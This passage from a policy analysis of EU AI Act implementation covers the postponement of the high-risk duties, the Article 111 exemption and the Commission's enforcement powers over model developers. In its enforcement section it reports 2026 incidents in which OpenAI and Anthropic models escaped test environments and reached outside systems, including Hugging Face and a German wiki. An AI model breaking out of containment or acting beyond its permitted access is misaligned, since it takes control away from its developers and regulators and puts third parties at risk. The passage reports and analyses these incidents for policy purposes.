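In its proposal, the Commission argued that the delays risked "significantly increasing the compliance costs for businesses and public authorities". That fairly describes the position of most Annex III providers. The firm with the CV-ranking tool had the text of the Act from July 2024 and could assess the tool itself. Without guidance or standards, it might test the wrong things and have to repeat the work, or hire lawyers to justify choices that a standard would have settled. These costs are real,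 especially for a small firm, but they would not have prevented it from complying.

The firm with the CV database faces more uncertainty. It can treat the product as high-risk and perhaps waste money, or claim the exemption and risk a penalty. Final guidelines would reduce that risk, though probably not remove it.

A firm can also comply when its country has no market surveillance authority. The absence mainly hurts rejected applicants, who have no national authority to investigate the tool, and careful firms, whose competitors can ignore the rules with little fear of inspection.

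A shortage of notified bodies, the outside assessors, could have kept a product off the market. By 2 August 2026, the original starting date, the Commission had cited no harmonised standards and adopted no common specifications, so a company launching new facial-recognition software would have needed an outside assessor. It could have used one in another member state, but if none was available anywhere in the EU, it could not have lawfully sold the software. The delays in appointing authorities and assessors were therefore a stronger reason to postpone the duties for biometric systems than for CV tools, but the EU postponed both to the same date.

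## How the deadline for high-risk systems was moved

On 3 July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop", Euronews (2025) reported. A clock-stop postpones the dates on which a law's duties apply but leaves most of the duties unchanged. The companies wanted this for both the duties on general-purpose models, due to begin a month later, and the high-risk duties, due to begin thirteen months later.

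The companies wanted the pause partly to have a reasonable time to comply and partly to let the EU simplify the rules further, according to the extract in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. These aims conflict to some extent, because firms need to know the rules to prepare for them, and the prospect of simpler rules gives them a reason to wait.

The Commission had given the companies some reason to hope for a delay. In June it had said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance were late, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, had promised a decision by the end of August if standards and guidelines would not be ready. Several member states also favoured a pause, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU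 Commission says* (2025).

The Commission refused the day after the letter appeared. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said "there is no stop the clock" and that the Commission had to respect the deadlines in the law, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Those deadlines were a good reason not to suspend the law unilaterally, but the Commission could still propose an amendment. The headline of Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* qualified the refusal with "at this stage", which turned out to be right.

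Virkkunen still supported the timetable in September. By then CEN and CENELEC had missed their second deadline for the standards, and on 16 September the Commission opened a four-week call for evidence on simplifying its digital laws. According to the European Parliament's research service, several business groups responded by asking for later dates for the high-risk rules, while NGOs and private citizens opposed a delay. On 19 November, four and a half months after refusing a delay, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI.

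The companies got less than they had asked for. The proposal would delay the rules by up to 16 months for Annex III systems and up to 12 months for Annex I systems. It did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models, and those duties had already applied for more than three months. Mistral, whose chief executive had signed the letter asking for the pause, signed the Code of Practice within a month of that request.

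### A start date that depended on the Commission

The European Commission proposed that the high-risk duties begin a set time after it formally decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines. Annex III duties would begin six months after the decision and Annex I duties twelve months after it. If the decision came too late or never came, the duties would begin anyway, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

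If the Commission had made its decision on 1 July 2027, the duties on the CV-screening tool would have begun on 2 December 2027, the latest permitted date, because six months from the decision would have been 1 January 2028. A manufacturer of medical devices containing AI would have had its full twelve months, until 1 July 2028. If the Commission had decided on 1 February 2027, the duties on the CV-screening tool would have begun six months later, on 1 August 2027.

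This mechanism would have spared firms from having to comply before help was available, unless the latest date arrived first. The main difficulty is that "adequate" was open to interpretation. The Commission could have waited for all the standards it had requested, or decided that a few standards and a set of guidelines were enough. It would also have been judging its own work, since it writes the guidelines and assesses the standards. A software firm would have had to guess the outcome and might then have had only six months' notice.

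The mechanism would also have made less difference than it seems to. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, so even an immediate decision could not have started the Annex III duties before late January 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have had no effect on those duties. If the standards on bias and datasets move at the pace of the first standard, the Commission will not cite them until after that date. If the Commission had waited for them, the duties on the CV tool would still have begun on 2 December 2027.

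### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

In February 2026, Ireland called fixed dates "essential to provide legal certainty for all stakeholders", and Denmark also supported them, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). The Council's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), circulated on 5 March, replaced the mechanism with the two dates. Parliament's committees did the same on 18 March, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

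*Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) shows that the Commission, Parliament and the Council were all working with the same two dates. The Commission had proposed them as the latest possible dates, but Parliament and the Council made them fixed. This gave companies certainty, but it also meant the public could no longer benefit from an earlier start.

Business groups disagreed about when the duties for high-risk systems should begin. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the start date to depend on standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the duties to begin a year after the standards were in place. Large technology companies can probably manage without standards more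 easily than small firms can, which may explain part of the disagreement.

With a fixed date, the firm selling the CV tool can plan its hiring, testing and contracts. But it no longer has any assurance that help with compliance will arrive before the deadline. If the standard on bias is not ready by December 2027, the firm will have to comply without it, as it would have had to under the original August 2026 deadline.

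Denmark saw this problem and asked for the relevant guidance to be available at least six months before the duties begin. The EU's final amending regulation only partly meets this request. It gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The Commission must also explain by 1 August 2027 how manufacturers can combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product law. The legislators did not postpone the Commission's duty to publish classification guidelines, though the deadline for those had already passed.

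For support measures in general, the regulation contains only a recital, or preamble statement, that the Commission should ensure they are in place "in due time". Recitals explain a law but do not create duties by themselves. The Commission also cannot force CEN and CENELEC to finish a standard.

### Six days before the old deadline

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
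| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its negotiating position |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions |
| April 2026 | Negotiators fail to reach an agreement |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the agreement by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the act |
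| 24 July 2026 | The act appears in the Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | The act enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the Annex III duties |

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records the March vote, and Parliament also published the result of the final vote in June. Only a small proportion of members voted against the change each time, but many more abstained in June.

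SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a report on the May agreement, mentions the breakdown in April. A legal analysis on Mondaq attributes the delay to a dispute over Annex I, the list of regulated products. The new dates did not cause the breakdown. In March, several business organisations had argued that sectors with their own safety laws should deal with AI through those laws. The final act does this for machinery. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

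The legislators also used the amendment to ban AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Finland, which wanted companies to know the new dates well in advance, had warned in February that adding new bans would complicate the talks and push the result closer to August. A law containing only the postponement would probably have been quicker, but firms had to wait for agreement on the whole package.

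Meanwhile, the old deadline still applied. As the final negotiations began, the law firm A&O Shearman advised businesses to keep planning for 2 August 2026, even though it thought the negotiators would probably accept the new dates.

EU regulations enter into force 20 days after publication unless they set another date. For this one, that would have been 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk duties were due to begin. The legislators therefore shortened the period to three days "as a matter of urgency".

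Recital 40 attributes the postponement to "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and to the delay in setting up national authorities. According to the recital, these problems threatened the effective application of the duties and risked raising costs "in a way that does not justify maintaining their initial date of application". It is odd to list common specifications as delayed, because the Commission had decided not to write any for the time being.

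The legislators gave companies much less time elsewhere in the same act. The Commission had proposed giving providers of generative AI systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to start marking the systems' output as artificial, but the final act gave them until 2 December 2026. The new bans applied from the same day. The duties on general-purpose models kept their 2025 application date, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

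### What happens to a CV tool first sold in late 2026

For some products, the postponement delays the duties by more than 16 months, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt under Article 111 until their design changes significantly.

Suppose the software firm first lawfully sells its CV tool on 1 November 2026 and never significantly changes the design. Under the 2024 timetable, the high-risk duties would already have applied for three months, so the tool would have had to comply from the first sale. Under the new timetable, the duties begin on 2 December 2027, 13 months after the first sale, so the tool remains exempt even when the firm sells it to new customers after that date.

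Other cases work out as follows:

| CV tool | Under the 2024 timetable | Under the new timetable |
|---|---|---|
| First sold June 2026, no significant change | Exempt | Exempt |
| First sold November 2026, no significant change | Must comply from first sale | Exempt |
| First sold November 2026, redesigned March 2027 | Must comply from first sale | Exempt, because the change precedes the duties |
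| First sold November 2026, redesigned March 2028 | Must comply from first sale | Must comply from the redesign |
| First sold November 2026, intended for public authorities, no significant change | Must comply from first sale | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| First sold January 2028 | Must comply from first sale | Must comply from first sale |

The exemption has no end date for a private employer's tool. It also seems to cover employers that use the tool as well as the firm that supplies it, because Article 111 applies to "operators" of existing systems, a term that includes deployers. A bank using an exempt tool would apparently not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties, including the duty to tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help decide about them. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply, as do data-protection and anti-discrimination law.

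It is hard to tell what counts as a significant change. Recital 39 states that existing systems may stay on sale "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but also that a significant change triggers the duties. A minor correction to the user interface should therefore not trigger them. Replacing the tool's language model probably would, since the new model could rank applicants quite differently. Retraining the existing model on new CVs is somewhere in between. The Commission's planned guidance on substantial modification would help clarify this.

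The reference to individual units suits lifts better than software, because a manufacturer can keep making the same lift for years but few software firms could sell an unchanged CV tool for long. The need to update software will limit the exemption in practice, but the exemption still gives firms a reason to release products before December 2027 and to avoid large changes afterwards, including changes that would make a tool fairer.

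Exemptions of this kind are normal in product law, and the 2024 Act already had one. Without it, firms might have to withdraw systems that their customers depend on. The postponement lets another 16 months' worth of new Annex III systems qualify.

### How much evidence the Commission had

The European Commission based its proposal on several rounds of consultation. In the spring and summer of 2025, it received 718 responses to three consultations that were mainly about AI adoption, cybersecurity and data policy but included questions on simplification. In September and October, it received 513 responses to a call for evidence on the whole package of changes to digital law. It received 106 more from a separate panel of small and medium-sized businesses.

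These numbers show that many organisations had views on EU digital rules, but they give little indication of how many wanted the high-risk duties postponed. The proposal gives no such count. According to the European Parliament's research service, small and medium-sized businesses asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance "rather than legal changes". A postponement is a legal change, although a firm might reasonably accept more time if it can't have the guidance.

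The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares the costs and benefits of different options. Its own rules call for one when it has a choice between policy options, but it called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no options that it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept, since Parliament and the Council soon chose a real alternative when they replaced the Commission's mechanism with fixed dates. The Commission could also have compared a shorter delay, a delay only for biometric systems, or an earlier start for simple duties such as logging.

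It estimated that the whole proposal would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. The later high-risk dates would account for only €68 million to €204 million. The largest saving, €222.75 million, would come from removing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Parliament and the Council restored a weaker version of that duty, so the actual saving will presumably be smaller.

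Even the estimated saving from the later dates is uncertain, since its upper end is three times its lower end. Much of that saving is also likely to be temporary, because a firm that postpones testing and documentation until 2027 will still have to pay for them, unless its product becomes exempt under Article 111.

The proposal gives no corresponding estimate for people who would go without the protections in the meantime. The Commission did not expect the amendments to alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since they left its scope and its requirements for high-risk systems unchanged. But if a requirement starts 16 months later, people go without its protection for those months.

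### The arguments over the delay

Supporters of the delay argued that firms should not have to comply before they know what compliance involves. This argument is strong in the case of facial-recognition software, which firms might have had no legal way to sell without the delay, but for the CV tool it is mainly about cost. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, thought the longer timetable was reasonable.

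Another reason for the delay was that there were too few national authorities, which would have made enforcement uneven. But the EU could have done what it did with the duties on general-purpose models and postponed only the penalties, keeping August 2026 as the date when the high-risk rules began to apply.

The slow publication of training-data summaries suggests that keeping the original deadline would have had some effect, though not a large one. Small software firms might have behaved differently from the developers of general-purpose models, especially if their customers had insisted on compliance. A legal duty would at least have given a bank a reason to ask the maker of its CV-screening tool how it had tested for bias.

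Critics of the delay, including BEUC (the European consumer organisation) and Corporate Europe Observatory, were mainly concerned about the people affected by high-risk systems. The delay took away no existing rights, since the high-risk duties had not begun, but it postponed a requirement that firms look for problems such as discrimination in hiring software before selling it. EU law already prohibits discrimination in hiring, but it is a poor substitute for that requirement because it mostly helps people who already suspect that something has gone wrong. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the software ranked her or how it treated similar candidates.

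The delay is also unfair to firms that prepared on time. Suppose two firms sell similar CV tools, and one spent 2025 and early 2026 building logs, testing for bias and writing documentation. Its competitor did nothing and now has until December 2027, or much longer if its product qualifies for the exemption. The first firm can still use most of its work when the duties begin and can advertise it to cautious customers now. But it paid for that work earlier than it had to and may need to repeat some tests once the standards appear. The EU has also shown both firms that they can benefit from waiting, which could make the next deadline harder to enforce.

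The amendment does help firms that want to keep preparing. A new Article 4a lets a provider use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data will do. The provider must protect the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Legislators made this rule available before the high-risk duties begin to help providers prepare. The firm with the CV tool could therefore use data on applicants' disabilities to check whether the tool disadvantages disabled people, if it meets all the conditions.

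Another objection, that the EU delayed the rules without fixing them, is partly unfair. The act allows simpler documentation for somewhat larger companies and narrows the definition of a safety component, so that software meant only to improve a product's performance does not count as having a safety function. It also allows the Commission to limit duties that duplicate equivalent requirements in product law. Under certain conditions, existing assessors of regulated products can check AI systems from July 2026 to January 2028. Because this period ends about six months before the Annex I duties begin, it will mostly help manufacturers that want an early assessment.

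But the objection is largely right for the CV tool. The firm must still reduce risk to an "acceptable" level and use "sufficiently representative" data, and the amendment does not explain either term. Whether the extra time was useful depends on what the Commission and the standards bodies produce before December 2027.

Nothing in the act prevents the EU from postponing the duties again. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid further delays, but after the postponement in July 2026, companies may wait to see whether the new deadline holds.

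## Enforcement of the model duties since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. In the first year of the duties it had relied on their voluntary cooperation. This caused difficulty earlier in 2026, when the Commission wanted access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI had volunteered access to a new model, IAPP reported, but Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the powers began it would "ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". By June Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe.

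### How a case can move from a question to a fine

The AI Office would normally start by asking for information. Under the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), the Commission can request the documents that a developer keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to check compliance. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends a request. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explained in August. Refusing to answer is itself an offence, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), so the Commission would not also have to prove that the model broke the rules.

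If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from its scientific advisers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) can require a developer to give access to the interface that customers' software uses, the source code, the weights and the servers that run the model. This access can be as wide as that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do, which is sensible because a developer that saw the test questions could prepare its model for them.

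The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Recent contracts could count against some of the best-qualified people, because developers pay outside specialists to test their models. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the draft rules as support for the EU's capacity to scrutinise models.

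The Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious concerns about systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. Withdrawal is straightforward if customers reach the model through the developer's servers. If anyone can download the model's weights, withdrawal would stop the developer from distributing more copies but would not remove existing ones.

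In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the law, but there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The last step is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The developer can then see the evidence, but normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts get the unredacted file.

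The Commission doesn't have to use every power in this order. For example, it can open proceedings over a missing document without testing the model. The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the Commission gained its powers.

The Commission cannot yet fine developers over models that were on the EU market before August 2025, because the duties on those models do not begin until 2 August 2027. The legislators presumably allowed the extra time because developers that had already trained a model would have to reconstruct records they had never planned to keep. The exemption matters less every month, since the most capable models of late 2026 all came out after the cut-off.

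### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw the requests from the providers' side. He described the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In its requests, the AI Office assumed that companies had used that time to check whether their models fell under the rules, prepare their documents and appoint a representative in the EU, and that they had either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

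Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but she did not name them at that point. She said the Commission had not asked every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. The Commission chose companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

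| Recipients | When | What the Commission asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Some developers of the most advanced models | August 2026 | Protecting models from theft by people or by AI; access for outside evaluators; use of outside safety advice; monitoring after release |
| More than 30 AI companies | August 2026 | Compliance with copyright rules, including training-data summaries |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | By November 2026 | Number of incidents; effects in the EU; changes to risk assessment, security and safety practices; whether new models are harder to monitor |

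Reports differ on how far the two sets of August requests overlapped. Euractiv treated the copyright requests as separate, but Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. Mätzler's account may reconcile them, since he describes extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Probably most of the companies received only the general questions and a few also received the extra ones.

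In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached the systems of outside organisations during tests, which gave the Commission a particular reason to ask about security. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July.

In opening remarks to the Commission's scientific advisers on 9 October, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. In an interview published on 12 October, she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI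 und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Two days later, she told an AI summit in Dublin that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules".

The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the story, says they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. If so, the new power made a difference within weeks, because the AI Office no longer had to accept whatever a company chose to send.

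The AI Office was not satisfied with the first round of information either. By late November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic the additional questions in the table, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Office asked how many incidents there had been, which suggests that officials did not think they had the full number.

Developers also have to report serious incidents without being asked, and this duty had an early test too. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on a separate incident from the spring, involving a dormant German wiki. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. It is also unclear which deadline applied, because the Code sets deadlines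 by type of harm and nobody had shown any measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the incident, not OpenAI or the AI Office, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on developers to report what they find.

### Whether the Act covers a model before its release

The Act exempts research, testing and development activity that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, so lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on them.

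Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He argued that its drafters had not foreseen that a model might escape during a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the model into service.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, the official said, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face, the platform affected by the OpenAI incident, operates worldwide and has customers in the EU.

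The wording of the Act favours Scannell if the model was never released. A company puts a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use, and a model that escapes has affected the market without anyone supplying it. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. An accident in a laboratory test doesn't fit that definition well.

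The Commission has a better argument from the purpose of the Act. Loss of control is one of the systemic risks that developers must address, and a model can escape as easily before its release as after it. Some of the Act's duties also apply before release. For example, a developer may have to notify the Commission about a model above the compute threshold while still training it. These provisions show that the legislators cared about the period before release, but they do not give the Commission a general power to police tests.

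The answer may also depend on facts that are not public. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model it had never released. But The Next Web reported that two models were involved, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on an exemption for activity before release. In September the Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

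Timing is also a problem, because the duties on models applied in July 2026 but the Commission had no power to impose fines until August. A developer would probably argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something that happened before then. The Commission could reply that weak security is a continuing breach if the developer has not fixed it.

For now, the Commission can avoid most of these questions. Both companies have models on the EU market, and Article 55 requires them to secure those models and assess their risks. If a developer could not contain an unreleased model, its precautions for released ones may also be inadequate, so the Commission can ask about those precautions. The dispute would become unavoidable only if the Commission tried to punish a developer for the test itself. The EU's Court of Justice would then make the final decision.

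### Who does the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38, which together made up about half of the office. About a month earlier, Agence Europe had reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

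The Commission has asked for 38 more people to work on enforcement, which would increase the office's staff by about a quarter. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described them as a new team that would begin monitoring AI companies, but according to Soares the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

Even with the new posts, the AI Office has few staff for the job. The August requests alone went to more than 30 companies, roughly one for each member of the compliance team. The team also has other work, including the AI systems that the 2026 amendment put under the office's supervision. The amendment gave the office separate powers to inspect those systems, impose fines and impose periodic penalties. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission was still writing the procedures for these cases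 in October. The draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

The AI Office can get technical help from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, and no more than three can be nationals of the same country. Most work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to the European Commission's page about the group.

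The panel advises on how to classify and evaluate models, and it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it believes a model poses a systemic risk. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call, which would save time in an urgent case.

In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models even in the year before it gained enforcement powers in August 2026, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it did not appoint the panel's members until ten months into that year, so until then there was nobody to send an alert.

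On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. Euronews reported that members worried that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices. Members also feared that many incidents might go unreported.

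Three reporting channels could help with that, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains who can use each one:

- People who work with a provider of models or systems can use a confidential Whistleblower Tool.
- Firms that build on someone else's model, such as the maker of the CV-screening tool, have a channel for reporting the model's provider. If such a complaint leads to proceedings, the firm can comment before the Commission closes them.
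- Anyone can use the Complaint Tool, but it covers providers of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

A publisher that thinks a developer ignored its copyright opt-out therefore seems to have no channel designed for complaints about models. The whistleblower channel is probably the most valuable for safety, because employees may know about incidents that their company has not reported. The Commission has not published how many people have used any of the three channels.

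The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. He will support its work on testing and evaluating models.

### No formal case by December

By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, compulsory evaluations or fines for any developer of a general-purpose model. Its strongest statement came on 11 September, when Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. He also said that the Act was "fully enforced", which was not true of the whole law, since the EU had postponed the high-risk duties weeks earlier.

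The absence of a fine after four months means little, because the Commission first has to collect answers, perhaps test a model, write preliminary findings and give the developer time to reply. A fine on a frontier developer would almost certainly be challenged in court, so officials have good reason to prepare carefully.

So far, the AI Office has been able to draft detailed requests, send them to companies on three continents within weeks and follow up when the answers fell short. Mätzler thought the office had "done its homework". The office has not yet shown that it can evaluate a frontier model well or defend a decision against a large company's lawyers. Neither the requests nor the replies are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies answered fully or changed their practices as a result.

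Some researchers and campaigners want the Commission to use its stronger powers early. Before enforcement began, a group of them wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, arguing that the rules would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Because so few people work on enforcement, she wanted them to focus on the handful of companies with the most capable models. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible incident had occurred.

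In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published a second letter, asking EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about things like training compute and test results. This second demand seems to me more important, because a fine for a poor risk assessment is hard to justify if the Commission cannot check the assessment.

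The Commission has so far preferred cooperation. An official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. There is a reasonable case for this, since a small office learns much of what it knows from the companies and would learn less if they expected a fine whenever they disclosed something. The Code of Practice also relies on good faith, and the AI Office had promised signatories some patience while they implemented their commitments.

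Fines also carry a political risk. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price". Most leading model developers are also American, but there is no public evidence that the political risk has held back the AI Office.

The Commission has the least reason to be patient with companies that still have not published a summary of their training data. Small non-commercial projects managed to publish theirs, and the Commission could prove a breach without testing a model or settling the dispute over research. If some of the companies it wrote to in August still have not published one by early 2027, fining one of them would be a much safer first case than pursuing the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

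## What explains the difference in speed

### How many months each text took

The Code of Practice took less than a third as long as EN 18286, the AI Act's first harmonised standard, which covers quality management. Work on the Code formally began on 30 July 2024, when the AI Office called for participants, and work on the standard on 22 May 2023, when the Commission issued its request. The table takes the standard's adoption and citation dates from Digital Policy Alert. "Recognition" means the Commission's finding that the Code was adequate and, for the standard, its citation in the Official Journal.

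| Months counted from | Code: final text | Code: recognition | EN 18286: final text | EN 18286: recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal start of the work | 11 | 12 | 38 | 41 |
| Publication of the AI Act, 12 July 2024 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 27 |

The gap shrinks to about two to one if both are counted from the Act's publication. Counting from then is fairer in one respect, because JTC 21 had until then been working from a text that legislators were still changing. But it leaves out almost 14 months of JTC 21's drafting, a head start that the Code's drafters did not have.

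The two texts also differ in legal force. EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity, so it had to go through a public enquiry, a vote by national bodies and an assessment by the Commission. These steps took exactly a year after the working group agreed on its draft, about as long as the whole Code took. But drafting the standard had already taken 29 months, so the formal steps account for less than a third of the total time.

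The table understates how far the high-risk rules have fallen behind, because the Code and the standards differ in scope. The Code covers all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 except the summary of training content, which has its own template, while EN 18286 covers only one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. In late October 2026, 41 months after that request, the standards on the other nine were still in development.

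EN 18286 was developed quickly for an EU standard. Such standards take six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems 38 months before the first high-risk duties were due to begin, so under the original timetable JTC 21 had about half the usual time to write a whole set.

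### Five possible explanations

There are at least five plausible reasons why the model duties started on time and the high-risk duties did not. Each would have different consequences for other rules.

- Model developers are few and similar, while providers of high-risk systems are numerous and varied. If this is the main reason, other rules that cover many kinds of firm should also be late.
- The AI Office convened the Code and let a small group of experts write it, while the standards needed consensus among national bodies. In that case, rules that rely on codes or guidelines should start on time, and standards should be late even for products without AI.
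- One EU body supervises models, but 27 countries had to set up authorities for high-risk systems. If that caused the delay, other rules that national authorities enforce should be late too.
- The model duties were lighter and built on what developers already did. We should then see delays wherever a rule demands new engineering.
- Political and industry pressure was stronger against the high-risk duties. The delays should then match what the most powerful companies asked for.

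The Act contains only a few sets of rules to compare, and most of these features occur together in the high-risk duties. The comparison can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not how many months each cause added.

### The bans started without standards

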